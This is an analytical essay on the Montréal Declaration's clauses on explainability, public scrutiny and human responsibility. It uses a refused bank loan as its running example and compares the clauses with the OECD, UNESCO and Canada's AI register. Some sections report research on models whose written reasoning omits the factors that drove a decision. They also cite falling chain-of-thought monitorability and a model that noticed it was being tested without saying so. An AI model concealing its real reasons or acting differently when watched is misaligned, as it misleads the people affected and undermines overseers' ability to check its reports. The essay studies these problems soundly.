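Robbins, a philosopher then at Delft University of Technology, agrees that a refused loan calls for an explanation but rejects any general principle that AI must be explainable. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it can do, regardless of who or what made it. Robbins would expect a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started to dance, and would find it odd to say that children in general must be explainable.

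The clauses partly avoid this objection because they cover only decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. Robbins anticipated that answer, arguing that once a principle specifies which decisions need explaining, it is no longer a principle about AI. Clause 5.2 largely supports this point, since it takes its standard from human decision-makers. That seems a minor drawback, because a bank's managers may need to be told that an old duty still applies to a new machine.

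A second, stronger objection to clause 5.1 is that requiring explanations would prevent useful applications. Robbins describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and detected the problem about 30 seconds faster on average. Callers would gain nothing if the service switched it off because its makers could not say which features of a voice it responds to. The clause covers processes that "make decisions", which fits the bank's scoring system better than a program that only alerts an operator, but the boundary is not clear. The program is also less harmless than Robbins first suggests. Robbins acknowledges in a footnote that operators may come to assume that no alert means no heart attack.

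The third objection, which Robbins calls a catch-22, concerns loans directly. Suppose a machine-learning system, which works out its own rules from past data, rejects an applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The explanation is useful because it lets a human see that these grounds are improper. But to see this, the human must already know which grounds are proper. Robbins argues that the bank could then write those grounds into an ordinary program, whose reasons can be inspected from the start, and would not need machine learning.

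This argument is flawed because a bank can know which grounds are proper without knowing how much each should count. It may be sure that debt and length of employment are relevant, but not whether a certain level of debt should lower an applicant's score by 15 points or 9. A machine-learning system can estimate that from past loans, and an explanation can then show whether the system relies on anything improper. Robbins could answer that the bank should fix the weights once it has learned them and use the resulting table. That is good advice, and a bank that took it would easily meet clause 5.1. The catch-22 is therefore a weaker objection to the Declaration than to banks that want to use an opaque system and explain it afterwards.

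Robbins also disagrees with clause 5.2 about who should receive the reasons. If the reasons are meant to let someone accept, overrule or disregard the machine's result, they should go to the person using the system. An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her cannot easily tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but a lending specialist can. Robbins allows that other ethical goals, such as showing people how to get a better result next time, may require an explanation for the applicant too. That exception could cover most of what the applicant wants. She also knows better than a specialist whether the debt in the file is hers, even if she cannot judge the bank's lending policy.

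*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* takes the more radical view that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. For a bank, this might mean checking whether the people it refused would have defaulted more often than those it accepted, and whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. Such checks would be much better than individual letters at finding the postal code problem. But the woman would learn nothing from them about her own file, so they can supplement reasons but not replace them.

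### The reply that human reasons are opaque too

Clause 5.2 uses human justification as its standard, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. A loan officer may sincerely believe that she refused an applicant because of his debt when the real reason was his accent. Nobody can fully explain what goes on in her brain, yet we accept the brief reasons she gives. Some researchers conclude that asking more of a machine would be a double standard. If they are right, clause 5.2 sets a low standard, and any plausible story about the most important factors would meet it.

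Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that people who give a reason for a decision tend to regulate their later conduct by it. An officer who tells one applicant that his debt was too high will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with that debt the same way, and her colleagues can remind her if she doesn't. When separate software explains a neural network's decision, the explanation has no such effect on the network's later decisions. This is a good reply where the explanation and the decision come from different processes. It has less force against the points table, which treats equal files equally without such pressure.

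People also make decisions in settings that others understand. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues, in discussing medicine, that our knowledge of social norms makes human decisions more intelligible than those of AI, even when the decision-makers cannot give their reasons. Maclure similarly answered that comparing one brain with one neural network leaves out the institutions in which people reason. The loan officer works under a written lending policy, keeps a file and answers to a supervisor, all of which let others check her reasons.

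The comparison with human decision-makers therefore limits what anyone can ask of a machine, but it doesn't excuse opacity. Nobody expects a loan officer to explain a decision by describing what happened in her brain, and clause 5.2 doesn't require the equivalent from a computer. When she explains a machine's decision, though, the clause does require her to give the reasons that shaped it, which has turned out to be hard to guarantee for modern AI.

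### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can generate fluent reasons for anything. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought, and a bank could be tempted to copy it into the refusal letter. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the relevant information in the question reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when some of it bypasses them. One way to test for this is to alter the written steps. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using them.

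*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the earlier evidence. In several experiments, researchers put a hint in a question, and models often followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work found that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs the written steps to reach the answer. This gives a loan applicant little assurance, because deciding on a short application is not hard and a model can probably do it without written steps.

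In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on up to 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model suggested characteristics that might affect the decisions. For each one, software produced two versions of each application that differed only in that characteristic. The researchers looked for characteristics that shifted decisions by more than chance could explain. They classed such a characteristic as unstated if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

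Every model had at least one unstated factor in its loan decisions. Five of the seven favoured female applicants, by between 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version of an application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither response mentioned religion. The rejection cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across the whole set, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between versions.

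Religion acted here much like the postal code in the invented table. It was probably a minor influence on most applications, but it changed the outcome of some borderline ones. In those cases, a letter based on the model's reasoning would have named the debt ratio, which may well have been the most important factor, and left out religion, which made the difference. Such a letter could satisfy the wording of clause 5.2 and still mislead the applicant.

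The experiment has weaknesses. An AI wrote the paired applications, and rewriting one characteristic can accidentally change others. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed characteristics for problems like this, but it may have missed some. The software that judged whether a model had cited a factor agreed with human judges 84% of the time, and its errors mostly made the count of hidden factors too low. All seven models date from 2025. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair. These limitations don't explain the religion case, in which the finances were identical.

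A model's counterfactual explanations can also be tested, and Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found them poor in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. They tested each model on every possible combination of these features, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. Then they asked the models to describe a change that would have reversed the prediction.

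The models usually proposed a change that worked but was far too large. When asked how to turn a house priced below the threshold into one above it, OpenAI's o3 chose the biggest house in the data, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change less than 3% of the time. When the researchers explicitly asked for the smallest change, the models found it about 15% of the time but tended to propose changes that were too small to work. On an income-prediction task, the share of proposals that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

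Telling the loan applicant to clear all her debts, double her income and stay in the same job for ten years would be excessive. The advice would be correct but of little use. If she were told only to pay off her debt, she would end up with 49 points and be refused again. This insufficient advice would do more harm, because she would act on it.

Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change their own classifications. The share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The findings are compatible because Mayne and colleagues could compare each proposal with the true smallest change, which nobody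 can identify for a film review.

Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when they told a model to identify the key evidence first and then edit it, the edits more closely matched the passages human readers had marked as important, but changed the model's own answer less often. A bank that judged explanations by how sensible they sounded could therefore choose the less accurate ones.

### Whether the makers understand current models

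Clause 5.1 is about the makers, who can look inside a model as well as read what it writes. How well current models meet it depends on how much understanding the glossary requires. An AI company's engineers know their model's design, its training procedure and the value of every parameter. If that counts as understanding the mathematical model and the processes that determine it, every neural network is intelligible and the clause rules out nothing. The clause only has a purpose if the makers must also be able to find out why the system reached one decision rather than another.

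The largest language models fail that stricter test. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from what Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The people best placed to meet clause 5.1 have thus put more immediate problems ahead of the complete understanding it seems to call for.

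Lindsey also describes a trend that makes it harder for makers to understand their systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Studies of older models may therefore make the newest models' written reasoning seem more reliable than it is, because written reasoning was most reliable when the model needed it to solve the problem, and newer models need it less often.

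The makers have better tools for understanding their systems than they had in 2018. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn another model's internal activity into a written description, and a second to rebuild the activity from that description alone. The more closely the rebuilt activity matches the original, the more information about it the description must contain. The method can reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that a model has inferred from context. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it also found signs that the model had detected that it was being tested but had not said so.

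A bank's auditors could use such a tool to see whether a model had inferred an applicant's religion, which they could never learn from its written reasons. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. Showing that the model inferred an applicant's religion also doesn't prove that the inference affected the decision. The paired applications that Arcuschin and colleagues used are better evidence of such an effect, and they don't require access to the model's internals.

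Some researchers are much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence that made neural networks look hopelessly tangled, and that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. Even if it does, a bank that knew what single neurons meant would still have to work out how a great many of them together produced one refusal.

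For now, a bank that let one of these models decide on loans would breach clause 5.1 on any reading that gives the clause a purpose. It could comply by using a points table or another system simple enough to follow. The clause also has a gap that has grown since 2018. It requires a system to be intelligible to its creators, but a bank that rents a language model from an AI company did not create it. Read literally, the clause would be satisfied if someone at the AI company understood the model, even if nobody at the bank did.

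### How other declarations word the duty

The most influential texts that followed the Declaration contain more exceptions. The OECD principles call for information that enables affected people to understand a system's output. Since the 2024 revision, they ask for plain information on the factors and logic behind that output only "where feasible and useful". The European Commission's expert group wanted decisions to be explainable to those affected "to the extent possible". Its guidelines state that it is not always possible to explain why a black-box system produced a given result, and for such cases they suggest other measures, such as records that let an auditor trace what happened. They also call for more explanation where a wrong result could do more harm, and for wording that suits the recipient, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

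UNESCO's Recommendation is closer to the Declaration because it covers both how a system works and the reasons for its results. Its idea of explainability includes how each building block of an algorithm works and contributes to the outcome. It also says that individuals should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, which avoids the doubt created by the word "or" in the Declaration's clause 5.2. But it allows explanation to be limited for the sake of other aims, including privacy, safety and security.

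In the earlier Universal Guidelines, the right to know the basis of a decision includes, as Robbins quotes it, access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind the outcome. A loan applicant would get the bank's reasons and some account of its method, though the guidelines do not guarantee that she will understand either. The Asilomar clause on court decisions requires an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, so a judge could receive one even if the defendant did not.

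None of these texts asks for the same kind of justification that a human decision-maker would have to give, as the Declaration does, and none is as absolute as clause 5.1. A bank with an accurate neural network that nobody can explain would have to replace it under clause 5.1, but under the OECD and European wording it could disclose whatever was feasible and keep using the network. The flexible wording is better suited to a principle that has to cover every industry, and it would let the emergency service keep its cardiac arrest program. The Declaration's stricter rule is easier to defend for loans, because a bank can use a points table instead, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, and the applicant can check the sum.

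## Public scrutiny: notice, access to code and reporting of errors

An explanation of one refused loan covers only that application, so it can easily miss a flaw like the small postal code deduction in the invented points table. Most of the Declaration's clauses on examining whole systems are in principle 5, and a few are in principle 8, on prudence.

| Clause | What it asks for | Who must act | For whom | Left undefined |
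|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Access to the code of public and private algorithms, for verification and control | Not named | Relevant authorities and stakeholders | "Code" and "stakeholders" |
| 5.4 | Reports of errors, unexpected effects, security breaches and data leaks | Not named | Authorities, stakeholders and those affected | How serious the problem must be, and the deadline |
| 5.5 | Access to the code of decision-making algorithms that public authorities use, unless misuse would be dangerous | Public authorities, by implication | Everyone | Who judges the danger |
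| 5.6 | The opportunity and skills to deliberate on public systems with a significant impact | Not named | Citizens | When this happens, and whether it changes anything |
| 5.7 | The ability to verify at all times that a system does what it was programmed for and is used for | "We" | "We" | Who checks, and by what standard |
| 5.8 | Notice that an AI system made a decision | Not named | People using a service | How large a part the system must have played |
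| 5.9 | An easy way to tell a chatbot from a person | Not named | Users of the service | Conversations that a person and a chatbot share |
| 8.3 | Strict requirements and harmless tests before a system goes on the market | Not named | Authorities and stakeholders, who may examine the tests | The pass mark |

Most of these clauses describe what should happen without specifying who is responsible for it. If a bank rents its scoring system from a software company, each can interpret the duty to open the code as belonging to the other.

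The word "stakeholders" determines who may look at a private company's code. The Declaration's wording suggests a narrower group than everyone affected by AI. Its clause on errors lists the people affected separately from stakeholders, and its clause on public systems opens their code to "all", which would add little if stakeholders already meant almost everyone. The refused applicant would therefore probably need a regulator, or perhaps a consumer organisation, to look at the bank's code on her behalf. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the formal text of the OECD principles, defines stakeholders more broadly, as everyone involved in or affected by AI systems, even indirectly. Under that definition, she could ask for the code herself.

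### Notice of decisions and chatbots

Someone who doesn't know that a system decided her case has little reason to ask how it works. Under clause 5.8, people using a service should know if a decision affecting them "was made by" an AI system. A bank could avoid giving notice by having an officer sign every refusal the system recommends, since the officer would then have made the decision. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, people should also be told when AI only informs a decision, which would cover the bank's refusals. The OECD wants people to be aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work, but an applicant may not have interacted with a program that scored her file in a back office.

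Under the broader UNESCO wording, notices would be so common that people would soon stop reading them. Much office work now uses software with some AI in it, and even a letter that someone had run through a translation tool would carry a notice. A sensible compromise would be to require notice whenever a system's output could have changed the result, whoever signed the letter.

Clause 5.9 is easier to apply, because a bank can label its chatbot. But it is unclear how it applies when an employee sends a customer a reply that a language model drafted. The clause also covers only conversations, and people now have the same doubts about images, recordings and articles. In July 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) opened a public consultation on AI transparency, which covers both how people can know when they are dealing with an AI system and how they can judge where online content came from.

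### What code reveals about a learned model

A regulator might ask the bank for its code under clause 5.3. If the bank uses the points table, the program may be a dozen lines that add up an applicant's points and compare the total with 60. The number of points for each factor may be in a separate file. Inspectors who saw only the program would not learn that applicants can lose points for their postal code.

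A large language model is divided in much the same way. Its code specifies how the parts of the network fit together and what arithmetic to perform, and may be only a few thousand lines long. The weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold what the model has learned. The bank could change who gets credit by retraining its model on different loans, without changing the code.

| What the inspectors receive | What they could find out | What they still would not know |
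|---|---|---|
| Code only | The model's design, and any fixed rules around it, such as a pass mark | Whether postal codes affect decisions |
| Code and weights | How the model responds to any application they invent, if they have the computers to run it | Which past loans taught it to respond that way |
| Training data | Whether the bank's past lending disfavoured some neighbourhoods | Whether the model picked up the pattern |
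| The bank's test results | Error rates for the groups that the bank measured | Anything the bank did not measure |
| Permission to submit test applications | Whether changing only the postal code changes the decision | How the model arrives at the decision |

For the postal code problem, the permission in the last row is far more useful than the code. Arcuschin and colleagues needed nothing else to find that religion was affecting loan decisions. If the bank rents a language model, inspectors would also need the bank's written instructions to it, since the same model may approve or refuse an applicant depending on those instructions.

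Université de Montréal's glossary has no entry for "code", but it defines an algorithm as the series of operations applied to input data to get the desired result. In a neural network the weights are part of those operations, so there is a good argument that clause 5.3 covers them. The clause's stated purpose, verification, also supports this reading, because nobody can verify a model from code that would run equally well with entirely different weights. The case for including training data is weaker, because the clause doesn't mention data, although the glossary says that a system's performance depends on the data used to train it. The OECD principles call for those who develop or operate AI to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, but give outsiders no right to inspect the records. UNESCO's text says that serious threats to human rights may require the sharing of code or datasets.

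Clause 5.7 might fill a gap left by access to code, because verifying "at all times" that a system does its job requires running it. Comparing a system's programmed purpose with its actual use would catch a bank that bought a model to predict defaults and then used it to pick customers for expensive insurance. But it would miss the bias in a model that the bank had trained to imitate its former loan officers. If those officers were biased against certain neighbourhoods, the model would reproduce that bias while doing exactly what the bank built it to do.

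### Errors

Clause 5.4 requires reports to the authorities, to stakeholders and to "those affected by the situation". If the bank discovered that its system had been counting some debts twice, it would have to tell the affected applicants, who might otherwise never find out, but it would not have to reconsider their applications. The clause also covers every "unexpected or undesirable" effect, however minor. A learned model produces small unexpected effects daily, so a company that followed the clause literally would send the regulator far too many reports.

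Clause 8.5 goes further. In sectors that pose a significant danger to "personal integrity and social organization", businesses and public institutions should share errors and flaws publicly and worldwide. This would let a bank in Montréal learn from a mistake in Lisbon. However, publishing a security flaw immediately helps attackers, so the usual practice in computer security is to tell the maker first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. Neither clause provides for a delay. The general duty of prudence in principle 8 would justify one, but a company embarrassed by a flaw could use the same argument to postpone publication indefinitely.

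### Testing, and algorithms too dangerous to publish

Clause 8.3 requires a system to meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity before it reaches the market, whether its maker sells it or gives it away. Tests of the system must not harm anyone's life, reputation or quality of life. Under this rule, a bank could not try out an unproven credit score on real applicants. It could run the score on old applications and compare the results with who repaid, although it would have no repayment records for the people it had refused.

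The clause is less strict than it sounds because it covers only systems placed on a market, which excludes a system that a bank builds for its own use. The Declaration's glossary also counts a system as reliable if it succeeds at least 51% of the time, which it equates with doing better than chance. If nine borrowers in ten repay, a bank that approved everyone would be right 90% of the time, so a system that was right 51% of the time would be useless even though it met the glossary's definition.

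The test results must be open to authorities and stakeholders, but clause 8.2 advises against public access to an algorithm whose misuse is likely and would endanger health or safety. Both provisions are met if a regulator can examine a model that might help someone make a poison but the public can't. It is less clear how much access university researchers, journalists and competitors should have. They may all claim to be stakeholders, and some of them would be the people most likely to notice a flawed test. A developer could let them work under supervision, or publish its test results without the dangerous details, but the Declaration doesn't choose between such arrangements.

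Public authorities have a slightly different exception. Clause 5.5 lets them withhold code that presents "a high risk of serious danger if misused", which, most naturally read, doesn't require the misuse to be likely. Neither exception clearly covers fraud detection systems, which people might learn to evade if the code were public. The Canada Revenue Agency uses such a system to look for fraudulent transactions. Publishing its code could cost the treasury money, but lost revenue is not obviously a serious danger, so the agency might have to publish it.

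### Canada's first federal register

Governments have mostly published registers, a more modest step than publishing code. A register lists the AI systems a government uses, with a short description of each. None of the Declaration's clauses mentions registers, but clause 5.6 calls for citizens to deliberate on public systems, which they can hardly do without knowing which ones exist.

Canada's federal government published its first register of AI uses on 28 November 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), it covers systems that departments are exploring or developing as well as those in use, but leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. The Government of Canada (2025) called it a "minimum viable product", an early version meant to attract comments. Officials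 compiled it from existing documents, including answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, and warned that some entries were incomplete.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 register entries, which came from 42 institutions. They counted what was in the register's fixed fields, then analysed the descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the algorithm itself, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion left to officials. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the four authors settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often coders working separately would have agreed, which limits confidence in their claims about how the register portrays AI but doesn't affect the counts.

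About 86% of the systems were intended for government employees. The study's abstract describes them as deployed internally for efficiency, which is slightly imprecise, since 39% of all the systems were in production and 44% were still in development. Systems used internally can still affect the public. For example, the Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search is a tool for officers that flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check or act on a flag.

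Das and colleagues found similar omissions throughout the register. Many entries describe what a system can do and how much time it will save, but few explain how staff are trained to use it or how often it is wrong. About a quarter don't specify their data. The researchers concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability". For example, a traveller can learn that Fuzzy Search exists, but not whether it flagged her or whom to ask for a correction.

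Whole systems may be missing too. The federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so most don't appear at all. Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses in processing applications for visas, study permits and work permits, is not listed under that name. It could be listed under another, or the department may not regard it as AI. Clause 5.6 is also weak here because it offers deliberation to "citizens", and the people whose applications go through Chinook are not citizens of Canada.

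The study acknowledges its limits. It examined the register and not the systems, so it could not cover undocumented tools or observe officials at work. A department may train its staff well without having written that down. The evidence therefore supports conclusions about what an outsider can learn, but not about how carefully the government uses AI.

Some of the systems would also be hard to open to further scrutiny. Outside vendors had developed 38% of them, including 46 systems from Microsoft, and only 6% were open-source. If a vendor's system makes decisions, clause 5.5 would require the department using it to publish code that it may have no right to publish. The department would have to negotiate that right before buying the system.

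### The case for a register as a first step

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gives the best defence of the register in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. She points out that the first version was never meant to show what the final one would look like, and that the government was right to make it public. Ontario also makes its ministries report their uses of AI, but only to the government itself. The federal register has a field for whether users are told about a system, which is a first step towards meeting clause 5.8. Scassa proposes adding links to the impact assessments that federal rules require for automated decisions, details of where humans oversee a system, and information on performance, including complaints.

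The register also includes some contentious systems, unlike some early registers. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on the pioneering registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which listed mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Because the list was published, Das and colleagues could see that Chinook was missing from it.

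Another argument for registers is that filling them in makes officials think. In *Algorithm Registers*, a study of the Dutch experience, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) called them "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". According to Peljto and colleagues' summary of the findings, watchdogs and oversight authorities found the entries of little use, and only 5% included an assessment of fundamental rights. But registering a system forced civil servants to consider whether they could justify it and what its legal basis was. The first version of Canada's register probably prompted less of this thinking, because officials compiled it centrally from old documents and departments only had to validate the result. If the next version used a standard form, as Scassa suggests, departments would have to answer the questions themselves.

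The value of this first step will depend on what follows. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promised a register with information on how models were trained, how departments look for bias and what accountability measures they have. The government asked the public for suggestions from January to March 2026 and said it would publish a summary of the replies in the autumn. That consultation covered only the register, whereas clause 5.6 of the Declaration more ambitiously asks that the public have a say in what the systems are for and where their use should stop.

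Other countries' registers suggest that the next version will not include a way to object unless someone deliberately adds one. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Only the United States' register had a field for appeals, and agencies often left it empty. Only two registers had a field for risks. A department could add a line naming the office that handles objections with very little effort. A traveller would still need notice to learn what happened in her own case, since a list of systems cannot reasonably be expected to provide that.

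### What the OECD and UNESCO ask of public bodies

The OECD's principles on transparency and accountability apply to a government department only as an operator of AI, just as they apply to a bank. The recommendations specifically for governments cover research funding, skills, data sharing, experiments and the review of existing rules. They do not include listing a government's AI systems or opening their code.

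UNESCO's Recommendation is much more demanding. Public authorities should assess both existing and proposed systems, starting with whether AI is appropriate for the task, and prohibit any use that would violate human rights. They should also monitor the systems they deploy. In fields such as policing, welfare and health care, independent authorities should monitor the social and economic effects. However, the assessments should be open to the public only "where appropriate", so a ministry could withhold an embarrassing one.

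The Declaration is stronger on public access to AI systems than on what agencies must do before adopting them. It would let anyone read the code of a welfare agency's decision system, but it doesn't require the agency to consider first whether it needs the system. Most governments have yet to provide even a complete list of the AI systems they use. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory register of its uses.

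## Human decision and responsibility

Some automated decisions would be wrong even if regulators examined every AI system and citizens had a complete list of them. Principle 9 of the Declaration addresses who should answer for those decisions. The clauses that matter most to the refused loan applicant are 9.2, which requires a person to make the final decision rather than the bank's system, and 9.5, which excuses the people behind the system if it was reliable.

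### The five clauses

Clause 9.1 makes human beings alone responsible for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations, so a bank cannot blame its software. Its wording leaves out loan refusals that the system issues with no officer involved, because these are not recommendations, and the bank itself, because a company is not a human being. The clause is presumably meant to exclude machines rather than employers, since a claim against the bank is usually more useful to an applicant than one against a loan officer.

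Clause 9.2 covers decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. "Where time and circumstance permit", a human being must take the final decision, which should be "free and informed". The French text, Déclaration de Montréal (2023), covers more cases because it has no exception for time and circumstance, but it is less strict because it uses "devrait" (should) where the English has "must".

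The exception for time is easy to justify, because a bank has a fraction of a second to block a suspicious card payment but can take a day over a loan. The exception for "circumstance" is more worrying. If it includes the cost of staff, it could cover most of the decisions the clause is about, because organisations often buy these systems to save staff time. It would be better to limit this exception to circumstances the organisation did not choose, such as an emergency.

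Under clause 9.3, human beings must always make the decision to kill, and they cannot transfer responsibility for it to a machine. It is unclear, however, whether an officer who orders a weapon to fire at any vehicle entering a zone has made the decision to kill a driver who arrives six hours later. Under clause 9.4, people who authorise an AI system to commit a crime, or negligently let it commit one, are responsible for the crime.

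Clause 9.5 limits responsibility. Under the clause, nobody can reasonably blame the users or developers of a system "proven to be reliable" if it causes harm while being used "as intended". The French text has "usage normal" (normal use), which can mean something different. If most banks used a score designed for credit cards to assess mortgages, that use would be normal but not intended.

### Deciding, approving, monitoring and reviewing

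A bank could claim that a human is involved in its lending under at least four arrangements, which protect the applicant to very different degrees.

| What the officer does | How it works at the bank | What she can catch | Is it a human final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | She reads the file and reaches her own view, with the score as one piece of evidence | Mistakes in the file and in the score | Yes |
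| Approves | The system proposes a refusal and she confirms or rejects it | Mistakes visible in what the system shows her | In form, but in substance only if she is free and informed |
| Monitors | The system sends out refusals while she watches for anything unusual | Breakdowns and strange patterns | Only in the cases she stops |
| Reviews afterwards | She checks some or all of the refusals once the letters have gone out | Mistakes that have already affected someone | No, though she may be able to reverse the result |

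*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels for such arrangements. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The first label does not clearly distinguish deciding from approving. An officer who forms her own view before seeing the score can compare the two, whereas one who starts from a proposed refusal has to find a reason to disagree.

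Clause 9.2 most naturally describes an officer who makes the decision herself. A bank could argue that an officer who approves the system's advice also takes the final decision, since nothing happens until she clicks. The words "free and informed" are the best answer to that argument. Her decision is not informed if she has 40 seconds per file and sees only the score, and it is not very free if her manager questions every loan she grants against the system's advice.

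### Reliable at 51%

Clause 9.5 depends on what "reliable" means, and the glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%. Suppose the bank's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 490 of them wrong, which makes it 51% reliable. On a literal reading, clause 9.5 excuses both the bank's staff and the developers if the bank used the system as intended, and clause 9.1 rules out blaming the machine, so nobody is to blame even though hundreds of people have been wronged.

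The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this, and the text supports reading "proven to be reliable" as proven reliable enough for the decision in question. Université de Montréal's glossary first describes a reliable system as one that performs its task "in expected fashion", and what people expect depends on the task. It then treats reliability as a matter of degree, so the range from 51% to 100% may describe degrees of reliability rather than set 51% as a pass mark. Clause 8.3 requires systems to meet strict reliability requirements before they go on the market. The reading guide also requires a coherent interpretation, and excusing nearly 500 wrong decisions would conflict with a principle against lessening human responsibility.

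That is the better interpretation, but the Declaration doesn't specify who decides what is reliable enough, and an overall percentage can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the system misjudges 40 of them and 10 of the other 900. It is 95% reliable overall but wrong for 40% of the immigrants. The developers could have found this by testing the groups separately. Clause 9.5 should not excuse them if they didn't run that test, and clause 6.1, on discrimination, is a good reason to read it that way.

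### Whether anyone is left to blame

Philosophers call this kind of problem a responsibility gap, in which somebody ought to answer for a harm but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, argued that we blame people for what they could foresee and control, but the makers of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do and its operators cannot fully control it. The machine cannot be blamed either, because it is not a moral agent. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them would be unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war. Clause 9.3 addresses that worry by keeping the decision to kill with people. Clause 9.5 allows a gap in other cases if the system is reliable.

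The argument is weaker for loans than for battlefield weapons. A bank may be unable to foresee which applicants its system will wrong, but it can estimate how many. Clause 9.5 also makes it difficult to plead ignorance, because proving that a system is reliable requires measuring how often it fails. The people relying on the clause therefore knew roughly how many wrong decisions to expect.

Knowing a system's error rate doesn't automatically make the people who build or use it blameworthy. A surgeon knows that a certain share of patients will have complications after a standard operation, and few people would blame her for them if she operated with care. The comparison supports clause 9.5 where errors are rare and the alternatives are worse. But the surgeon's patients agreed to the operation knowing the risk, while the loan applicant may not know that the bank uses a scoring system.

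Blame is also only one part of responsibility. The bank's staff might be blameless and still owe the applicant an account of what happened, and the bank might still owe her a corrected decision. The English clause mentions only blame, so it excludes neither obligation. The French clause is more troublesome because "faute" is also the term for fault in Québec's civil law, where a claim for damages usually depends on proving fault. A developer could try to cite the clause to argue against paying anything.

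A person can also be blamed too much. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a machine she could barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A loan officer who approves 300 scores a day could easily become one. One strength of clause 9.5 is that it covers people involved in a system's use, so it would protect her when the system is reliable.

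*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for human control. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. Tracing requires that behaviour to lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A bank's model would fail the tracking condition if it penalised a postal code when nobody at the bank thought postal codes should count. It would fail the tracing condition if the bank had bought the model from a vendor and nobody at either company could explain the penalty.

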